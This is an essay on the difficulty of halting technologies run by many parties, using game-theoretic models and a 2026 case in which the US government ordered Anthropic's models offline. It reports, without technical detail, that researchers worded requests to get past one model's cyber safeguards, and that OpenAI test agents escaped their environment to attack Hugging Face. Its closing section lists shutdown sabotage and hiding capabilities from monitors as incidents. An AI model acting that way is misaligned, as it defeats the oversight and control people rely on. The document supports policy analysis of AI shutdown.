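# Switching off a technology that many parties run: agreement, defection and the comparison with a single AI system

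## What it means to switch off something that many people run

A distributed technology is a technology that many independent parties run, none of whom can stop it for the others. The internet is the largest example. Governments, companies and billions of individuals each operate a piece of it, and almost any of them could leave without the rest noticing much. Bitcoin and the AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computer work similarly. To stop such a technology, the people who run it have to agree to stop, or somebody has to give an order that reaches all of them. They then have to stay stopped, although each might gain by starting again.

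Governments faced this problem in the 1980s with CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damaged the ozone layer, and they now face it with AI. Companies in several countries are competing to build more capable systems, and some of the people building them are frightened of the result. In September 2026, several researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that systems acting outside human control could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

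A common reply to such warnings is that people can just unplug the system. President Trump gives a version of it in the same article, saying that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) gave what he called a cartoon example, in which somebody gives an AI the goal of making humans smile. While the AI is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is far more capable than people, it finds a more effective method, which is to take control of the world and stick electrodes into people's facial muscles. Bostrom expected listeners to object that we would shut it off, and he gave two answers. The first was that this may not be easy if people have grown dependent on the system, and he asked, "where is the off switch to the Internet?" The second was that chimpanzees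 and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent machine could do that much better.

Unlike the chimpanzee argument, the internet argument doesn't depend on the machine being able to plan. The internet has no plans of its own, and it would still be extremely hard to turn off.

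Bostrom's question about the internet combines two obstacles: people who depend on a technology do not want it stopped, and nobody holds a switch for the whole internet. Either obstacle can occur without the other. During the Egyptian revolution of 2011, the government ordered the country's four national internet providers to change their settings so that no traffic could pass in or out, according to BBC Science Focus' *Is it possible to turn off the internet worldwide?*. Many Egyptians depended on the internet, but their government could still switch off the country's part of it. The magazine compares shutting down the internet worldwide to stopping every river at once, because the data pass through no single point and the internet's designers made its protocol route data around any part that is down.

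### Three meanings of "off"

"Switching off" AI can mean stopping one running system, stopping every copy of that system, or stopping everyone from building more, and each requires different people to act. People who argue about it often have different meanings in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them or what would shut down. Wintermeier (2026), in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, criticized the metaphor itself for hiding how widely the machinery is spread and the human decisions behind it.

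To stop one running system, whoever controls its machines has to act. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, as saying that at a local level, "You literally unplug a cable." The leading models take slightly more than that because, as Vox pointed out, Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. But a company that controls all of those machines can shut them all down, which is easier than stopping even two machines whose owners distrust each other.

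If the owner of an AI system cannot or will not switch it off, more parties become involved. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six successive responses to a system that has escaped control and identifies who is responsible for each. The first responses fall to the developer, the firm using the system and the company that rents out the computers, and the next to the operator of the data centre. If that operator is unwilling or out of reach, the job passes to the companies that carry the network traffic, and finally to the electricity utility or the government. By the fifth response, the outcome depends on firms that may never have heard of the system. Cutting it off means reaching many of them, and the effort can fail if they miss one path.

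Stopping every copy means finding everyone who holds one. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model, adapts it to its own business and runs it on rented capacity in someone else's data centre. The contract limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to turn the adapted model off. Training a model, the long computation that produces it, also takes far more computing power than running it. Colgan and colleagues observe that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have made it.

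Copies can also be in other countries. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that removing a globally entrenched system will require either coordination between states or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Vermeer told Hall that shutting AI down globally was "an almost impossible thing to do". In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) had already examined what somebody might try in desperation: an electromagnetic pulse set off high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. He chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and quickly. They suggest how drastic a shutdown without everyone else's consent might have to be.

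Preventing new machines from being built requires different tools from shutting down existing ones. Every party able to build a new one has to hold back, or its government has to make it do so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al., 2025) argues that if somebody has already trained a dangerous system, governance would need to focus on controlling its operation, and measures aimed at training would matter less. Deleting existing systems, in turn, does not stop new ones from being built, because a company that deletes every copy of its model still employs people who know how to make another, as do its competitors.

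Governments tend to raise that last difficulty. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The rest of the headline places those superintelligences in the US, and the worry is that a country that stops alone loses the technology but still faces most of the danger. A stop could work through suppliers instead. The Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Axios noted that the countries with access to these chips would still have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

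### Stoves in a valley

The terms are easier to learn from a smaller example, a town in a narrow valley where two hundred households heat their homes with wood stoves. On still winter days the smoke settles and everyone coughs. The stoves are a distributed technology because each household lights its own and none can put out a neighbour's.

A halt is a stop, by agreement or by order, to running or developing a technology. The town has a halt if the households promise each other to stop burning wood, or if the council forbids it. If the households agree to burn wood only at weekends, that is a slowdown, or partial halt.

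Defection means continuing to use a technology, openly or in secret, after others have stopped or after promising to stop. A household that signs an agreement to stop burning wood and then lights its stove at midnight has defected. So has a household that never signed but keeps burning wood openly after the others have stopped.

A chokepoint is a supplier, facility or service that many parties depend on, and through which a few can stop the rest. If everyone in a town buys wood from the only merchant whose lorry can climb the valley road, that merchant is a chokepoint, and the council can deal with one merchant instead of two hundred households. If people cut their own wood in the forest, the town has no chokepoint. Egypt's four internet providers were a chokepoint only for Egypt.

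Verification means checking that the other parties have stopped. In the valley this is easy because anybody can look up at the chimneys, but nobody can see from the street whether a computer is running a forbidden program.

### Why it matters that the stove is warm

People cooperate fairly readily against something that only harms them, and the result tends to last. Now suppose that the town's trouble is a burst water main that floods the cellars. The neighbours may argue over who pays the plumber, and some may leave the work to others. But every household wants the flood to stop, and once the plumber has mended the pipe, nobody has a reason to break it again.

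A wood stove pollutes the town's air but warms the house, so a household that stops using one gives up something it values and has a reason to start again every cold evening. The halt itself makes burning wood more tempting, because once 199 households have stopped, the one that continues has both clean air and a warm kitchen. The temptation can be stronger for businesses, since a firm that continues may also gain the customers of the firms that stopped. Whether the parties can stop together then depends on what each would do if it could count on the others to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by continuing whatever the others do, while in an assurance game, each prefers to stop if enough others do.

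AI companies are in the same position as the households with stoves. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in a simple case where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and its competitive position. He was describing a company deciding about its own system. When many companies are involved, each faces the same harms and also has to wonder whether the others are shutting down too.

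This gets worse over time as people come to depend on the technology. A new technology is easy to give up, but ten years later a hospital may use it to schedule its operating theatres, and a pension fund may own shares in the firm that makes it. Switching it off would then hurt particular people, who know they would be hurt and will fight to prevent it. Regulators face a similar problem with a bank that is "too big to fail". They have the power to close it but hesitate because other businesses could fail with it. Affection may have the same effect, since somebody who regards an AI system as a friend will not welcome a vote on turning it off.

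Gruetzemacher counts dependence on AI as one way of losing control of it. He adopts the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. His list of accidental cases includes one in which people depend on AI systems for so long that they are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off". I take "anyone" to cover groups as well as individuals, so this case fits the definition even if every machine still obeys its own operator. Similarly, two hundred people can each control a stove while their town has no control over the smoke.

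A technology also spreads over time. Engineers treat a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, as a design fault, and they add spare parts and second sites to remove it. A service that can survive a power cut in one building can also survive someone deliberately switching it off there, so anyone who wants to stop it has to find and deal with every site. Software spreads more easily than most things because a copy costs almost nothing, and people make copies for ordinary reasons such as backup or resale. The number of copies can grow unnoticed while it is small, and then grow too quickly for any committee to respond.

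Each new user of a technology is one more person with something to lose from a halt and one more whose consent it may need. A halt is therefore least disruptive and easiest to agree on early, when the evidence of harm is usually weakest. Preparation can reduce the harm a later shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher recommends spending in advance on food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and spare power capacity, partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

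### Five things to watch

We can compare cases as different as a refrigerant gas and a cryptocurrency by asking the same five questions about each. A single AI system with one owner is the easiest case on most of them.

1. How many parties must act? For the single AI system the answer is one. For a distributed technology it is the number whose refusal would defeat the halt, which may be smaller than the number who run the technology. The valley can put up with one smoking chimney. If a single remaining copy could do the damage, everybody counts.

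2. What does a lone defector gain? An owner who switches off its only system has no partner to cheat, though it may still lose business to rivals. In the valley the prize is a warm kitchen. In an industry it may be the whole market, and the prize can grow as more of the others stop.

3. How fast do the others find out? The detection time is how long a defector can continue before they do. A week of secret burning gains a household one warm week and no more. Where a head start lasts, a week of secret work may be worth a great deal, and verification has to be correspondingly quick.

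4. Is there a chokepoint? With one, a few suppliers or officials can do the work of a thousand promises. It lasts only as long as the parties cannot get what they need elsewhere, and the merchant's hold on the valley ends when a second lorry arrives.

5. Is there a substitute? The owner of an AI system can often fall back on an earlier version or a competitor's product. A household that can afford electric heating gives up little when it lets the stove go cold, and has little reason to light it again.

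## When stopping pays and when cheating pays

Suppose ten parties run a technology, and each active party does 1 unit of harm to every party, including itself. When all ten are active, each suffers 10 units. A party that runs the technology alongside m others also gains a benefit, b(m), which may depend on m. If it stops, it loses b(m) and avoids only the 1 unit of harm it was doing to itself. It is therefore better off continuing exactly when b(m) is greater than 1, and the harm it does to the other nine doesn't affect its decision.

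The benefit includes only what the technology gives beyond the next best alternative, so if a substitute brings b(m) below 1 for every party, all ten stop without any agreement.

Suppose one technology is a network good, like social media, which is worth more to each user the more others use it, with b(m) = 0.5m. Another gives a competitive advantage, which is worth most to a party that has it alone, with b(m) = 9 − 0.5m. With all ten parties active, m is 9 and either technology gives each party a benefit of 4.5, so each nets 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, compared with 0 if all ten stop.

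The two technologies look identical while everyone is running them, but their payoffs differ once all but one party has stopped. The last user of a network good has nobody to talk to, so it gains nothing and suffers 1 unit of harm. The last party with a competitive advantage gains 9 units and suffers 1, which leaves it 8 units better off than if it had stopped too.

| Others still running (m) | Result if a party stops | Result if it continues: network good | Result if it continues: competitive advantage |
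|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | +8 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | +6.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | +5 |
| 3 | −3 | −2.5 | +3.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | −9 | −5.5 | −5.5 |

The network good produces an assurance game, since a party does better to stop once fewer than two others are running. The competitive advantage produces a prisoner's dilemma, since a party does better to continue however many others stop, although all ten would gain 5.5 units by stopping together. As with the stoves, the advantage of continuing grows as more parties stop, from 3.5 units when nine others continue to 8 when nobody else does.

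### How many have to stop first

With the network good, all ten parties running and none running are both stable outcomes. The tipping point between them is at m = 2, where the benefit of running equals the harm. If seven parties stop, three others are still running, so each of the seven would gain 1.5 units by restarting and suffer a harm of only 1, and the halt fails. If eight stop, each of the remaining two gets a benefit of only 0.5, which is less than the harm. They stop too, and then no party has a reason to restart.

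Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) sets out a general theory of such choices, in which k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if nobody else does. Here k is 5 for both technologies, because five parties that stop each suffer 5 units from the five that continue, which is slightly better than the −5.5 each gets when all ten continue. With the network good, members of a group of five, six or seven gain by stopping together, but each would gain more by restarting, so a promise has to keep them from restarting until the group reaches eight. With the competitive advantage, the promise is needed at every size.

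Schelling began with ice hockey. After a player suffered a terrible head injury, *Newsweek* quoted another player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so "because the other guys don't". This player said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. He was describing an assurance game, in which each player is willing to wear a helmet if the others do. But many players also believed that a helmet made them less effective. If they were right, each would gain by taking his helmet off while his opponents wore theirs, and the league would need referees to check. So players on the same team can be in different games, depending on how they believe a helmet affects their play.

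Schelling thought communication may be enough to resolve an assurance game, since nobody has a reason to hold out once everyone expects the others to switch. A prisoner's dilemma requires coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each party's choice conditional on everyone else's.

Whether stopping pays also depends on the size of the harm. If each active party did itself 10 units of harm instead of 1, neither technology would be worth running and all ten parties would stop unprompted. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning safely.

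If the states are nearly level and do not think the catastrophe would be very bad, a race is the only stable outcome. If they think it would be worse, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing alone, which makes this an assurance game. If they think it would be worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The game can therefore change without any change in the technology, if governments change their minds about the danger. We don't know which game they are in now, because nobody has measured how bad governments privately think a catastrophe would be.

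### How long a cheater has

So far we have assumed that each party chooses only once. But most halts last for years, and the other parties can respond when one defects. Suppose cheating brings a party g units a year until the others find out after T years (the detection time). From then on, the cheater loses L units a year compared with having kept the agreement, because the others switch the technology back on or punish the cheater. Suppose also that the party values a unit next year at d units today, where d is a discount factor below 1.

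The yearly gains add up to g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) and the yearly losses to L d^T/(1 − d). The divisor is the same in both, so the threat of discovery deters cheating when

g(1 − d^T) < L d^T.

With d = 0.9 and a detection time of one year, this holds for any g up to 9L. Even a gain nine times as large as the later loss is not worth having, because the gain lasts one year and the loss lasts forever. If detection takes six years, g can be at most about 1.13L, and if it takes ten, about 0.54L. The punishment is just as severe, but the cheater discounts it more heavily because it comes later.

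In the ten-party prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gains 8 a year. If the others resume when they find out, everyone gets −5.5 a year instead of 0. At d = 0.9, the threat of resuming deters defection if detection takes four years, but just fails if it takes five. Deterring a less patient party, such as a company short of cash or a government facing an election, requires faster detection. At d = 0.7, the threat works if detection takes one year but not two.

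When T = 1, this is the textbook condition for cooperation in a repeated game. Young (2025) applies that condition to AI developers in *Who's Driving?* and assumes that an audit catches a cheating developer 80 per cent of the time. The theorem behind the condition holds only if everybody sees every defection, so audits that miss one cheater in five would make cooperation harder than the formula implies.

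The calculation assumes that the others can still hurt the defector after T years. If the defector's lead becomes decisive before then, so that it can dictate terms or protect itself from any response, L is zero even if the others then detect the cheating. Any positive gain makes cheating worthwhile in that case, whatever the discount factor.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries pause AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower resumes after one year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would find it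 in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

Two countries at the same level have less margin, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If being ahead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. That condition matters because in Gan's main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the longer race after the leader restarts. The danger there comes from what the follower could do with a temporary lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that verification stabilizes an AI agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

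Detection can deter cheating without being certain. Gan uses illustrative payoffs to a country of 2.5 for cooperation, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers. If timely discovery leads to an open race, a 32 per cent chance of it is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 comes to about 2.5. This protection is weak, since a country that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery 68 per cent of the time.

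### Who would carry out the punishment?

When the other nine parties resume running the technology to punish a cheater, their own payoffs also fall to −5.5. They would all then do better to forgive the cheater and return to the halt, so a cheater who expects this has little to fear.

The folk theorems in economics show that sufficiently patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain any feasible outcome, including full cooperation. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett objects that this assumes the players never renegotiate, whereas governments often renegotiate treaties. When three or more countries can renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation. A treaty is self-enforcing if each country prefers to join and comply even though no court or police force can force it to.

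*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models, both of which indicate that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. In the first, countries decide whether to sign while the treaty's terms and the behaviour of outsiders adjust. In the second, countries play a repeated game using only punishments that they would not want to renegotiate away.

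The reason is that, with the competitive technology, the ten parties could sustain a treaty of only five. If one member left a treaty of five, the other four would resume, because they would get −5.5 by resuming and −6 by staying stopped. The leaver would drop from −5 to −5.5, so no member gains by leaving. If one member left a treaty of six, the other five would still do better to stay stopped, and the leaver would go from −4 to +2. Members therefore leave any treaty larger than five. Five is also Schelling's k, the smallest group whose members gain by stopping together.

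Now make the technology more harmful, keeping the benefits as they were.

| Harm from each active party | Gain to each party if all ten stop | Stable size of treaty | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 73% |
| 2 | 15.5 | 3 | 37% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 2 | 23% |

As the harm triples, the gain from stopping together more than quadruples, but the treaty shrinks from five members to two. With so much harm at stake, even two parties gain by stopping on their own, so a third member can leave without fear that they will resume. Barrett argues that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains. The temptation to free-ride is then large, so deterring it takes a stiff penalty, and stiff penalties hurt the countries that impose them. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the costs and benefits.

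Barrett notes that the good record of treaty compliance may not be evidence against this theory, because countries may sign only what they would have done anyway, or accept obligations so weak that nobody is tempted to break them. He does count loss of reputation as a real punishment, since a country that breaks its word may find it harder to make agreements later. The theory applies only where no authority can enforce rules on the parties. If ten companies are all in one country, its government can fine them all, so the size of a voluntary coalition hardly matters.

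### Three ways to make a treaty larger

Trade sanctions are the best-known response. Suppose every treaty member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1 unit and the member nothing. An outsider facing six members loses 6 units of trade but would give up 6.5 by joining, so it stays out. With seven members it breaks even, and with eight or more it gains by joining. Sanctions turn the decision to join into an assurance game with a tipping point at seven, although the technology itself still creates a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett observed the same combination in real treaties.

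The assumption that refusing to trade costs the members nothing is weak. They lose customers and suppliers, so they may not carry out the threat. Barrett thinks the threat was credible in the CFC treaty mainly because members feared production would otherwise move to countries outside it. He is doubtful about such a threat for greenhouse gases, because making almost anything produces them and officials would have to work out the emissions behind every traded good.

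Issue linkage reserves something else the parties want, such as shared research or access to a market, for those who have stopped. In the ten-party model, this benefit would have to be worth more than 8 to each member, because a lone defector gains 8. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, worried that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy, and instead recommended breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Paying reluctant countries can also bring them in, but somebody then has to make sure that the rich countries keep paying.

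The third reply is a minimum participation clause, a version of Schelling's conditional choice under which the treaty takes effect only when enough parties have signed. If all ten must sign, a party that refuses gets −5.5 and a party that signs gets 0, so signing is the better choice as long as the clause is enforced. But if nine sign and the tenth refuses, the nine can still stop and get −1 each instead of −5.5. They therefore have strong reason to drop the clause and go ahead, and the tenth, knowing this, can hold out for its 8 units. Even if all ten sign, the clause doesn't prevent a party from cheating afterwards. It helps most in an assurance game, where each party fears being the only one to stop.

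### What people do when they play for money

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied the problem with a laboratory game, in which groups of six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not put in, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members lost everything they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

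A player who paid the fair share of €20 in a successful group was certain to go home with €20. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect an average of €4 at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Only the highest risk therefore gave a group a clear financial reason to reach the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most of these groups missed the target, and that only about half reached it even at the highest risk. This later study repeated the 90 per cent version and compared it with groups whose members started with unequal sums.

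I find that half more discouraging than the failures at lower risk, because these players lost nearly everything when €20 from each would have prevented it, and the last few euros could have saved the whole group. Each would rather the others paid, and a group can run out of rounds while its members wait. Talking helps somewhat. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt and what they expected did better, even in culturally mixed groups, though the committed free riders did not respond.

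Milinski's players knew exactly how much money would prevent the catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied what happens when players do not know the threshold for catastrophe. Players in such experiments pay for imaginary emission cuts, and everyone loses money if the group cuts too little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the pattern across this and related experiments. Groups that know the threshold usually stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost certain, although players still cooperate more than they do when there is no threshold.

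The ten-party model shows how this can happen. Suppose a disaster would make every party lose 20 units, and everyone knows that a single active party will set it off. With the competitive technology, a lone defector would gain 8 but lose 20, so each party stops if the others have stopped. Now suppose nobody knows how many active parties it takes to set off the disaster, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each additional active party then raises the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points, so a party that continues adds 2 to its own expected loss but gains at least 3.5. Every party therefore continues, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

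A halt can survive a little uncertainty about how many active parties it takes to start the disaster. If the number is equally likely to be one or two, a lone defector expects to lose 10, still more than the 8 it gains. With three equally likely numbers, it expects to lose only about 6.7, and the halt fails. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line in the laboratory and found that players' behaviour changed sharply around it, as the theory predicted. Research that locates a danger more precisely may therefore help secure a halt more than research showing that the danger is larger than people thought.

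It is debatable how much student groups playing for small sums can tell us about states and companies. I would put little weight on the success rates, since "about half" comes from groups of six people with €40 each and is not an estimate of a treaty's chances. The comparisons between versions of a game are more useful because the researchers changed only one thing at a time. If people cannot coordinate around an uncertain threshold in a simple game with clear rules, I would be surprised if governments found it easy under pressure from lobbyists.

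Governments and companies also act through representatives, who answer to voters or shareholders. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players chose people to decide for them, and they favoured those who used extortion to make others cooperate. Real negotiators also have advantages over laboratory players, such as years of contact and the means to reward or punish each other outside the game. In the laboratory, the experimenter records every payment, so a player can refuse to pay but cannot pretend to have paid. We can therefore learn almost nothing about secret cheating from these games.

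## One company's AI model, switched off by order

A government can stop a technology with a single owner without building a coalition, provided it has legal power over the owner and the owner obeys. In June 2026 the US government used such a power against Anthropic, and the company's two most advanced models were switched off worldwide the same evening.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way to word requests that got past Fable's protections. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing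 how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It did so late that Friday, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), and therefore less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

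### The letter

The government acted under export control law, which the Commerce Department normally uses to decide what American companies may send abroad. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

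The law probably does not stretch that far. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, while the model's weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

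Commerce could reply that access to a model is almost as good as having the model itself. A foreign developer can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a separate bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

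None of this slowed the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed the order before arguing against it. A company with offices, staff and a planned share listing in the United States has a lot to lose by ignoring a federal order while it waits for a court, so even a legally doubtful order can get it to comply within hours. A party in another country would have had much less reason to comply.

Restoring the models was almost as simple as switching them off. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. In the meantime it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system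 that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

The two sides disagreed about whether switching off the model was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In his view the technique made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. It later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, switching off one company's model did not remove the capability, because anyone who wanted that help could have got it from another company throughout the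 nineteen days.

### Who bore the cost

Customers lost a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the loss probably did little harm to most of them. They had had Fable for only three days, hardly long enough to build anything important around it, and the company's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best widely available model before Fable. An order after three years of use would have been much harder on them. Even so, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting after release, with no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous, because this left customers everywhere unsure what they could rely on. The models were also less convenient to use after they returned, since the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

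The order mainly damaged Anthropic's reputation. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially to list its shares. Kahn suggested that the order might make investors wonder whether the government would let Anthropic remain a leading AI company. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from such measures and said that they could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of material revenue losses, but in a passage about a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) expected wider harm, with OpenAI hesitating over its next release and foreign customers gradually moving to models from their own countries.

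The officials who gave the order bore hardly any of this. They lost no customers, and their careers did not depend on Fable being available, though Rozenshtein thought they wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Having so little at stake makes it easier for officials to order a shutdown when a system really is dangerous, but also when the order is mistaken or vindictive. Several commentators suspected this one was vindictive, since the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models.

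The order also seems to have changed the behaviour of a company that never received it. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework behind it in mid-October. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the threat of another export order makes the programme voluntary "in name only". He is inferring OpenAI's motives, but the inference is reasonable. If he is right, a government that has switched off one company's model can restrain that company's domestic rivals without any agreement among them; the same threat, however, has little effect on developers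 in China.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill designed specifically for AI shutdowns, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented it as a response to two incidents. One was the June shutdown, for which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law". The other involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

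Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could carry out complicated cyberattacks, and they escaped the test environment and attacked a real company. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it was strengthening the protections around its tests. Because OpenAI ran the agent, stopping it required no negotiation, though an owner can only switch off a system if it knows what the system is doing.

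The bill would apply to "covered entities" that run "covered technology". A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the going US price of cloud computing. A covered entity operates such a system or something built on one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would revise both definitions every year.

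A covered entity would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down altogether.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last step is sensible because it makes a later shutdown less disruptive. These measures all assume that one company controls the machines, or at least the accounts people use to reach them.

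The emergency power begins with a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four kinds of event outside structured testing. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, even if nobody is harmed. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

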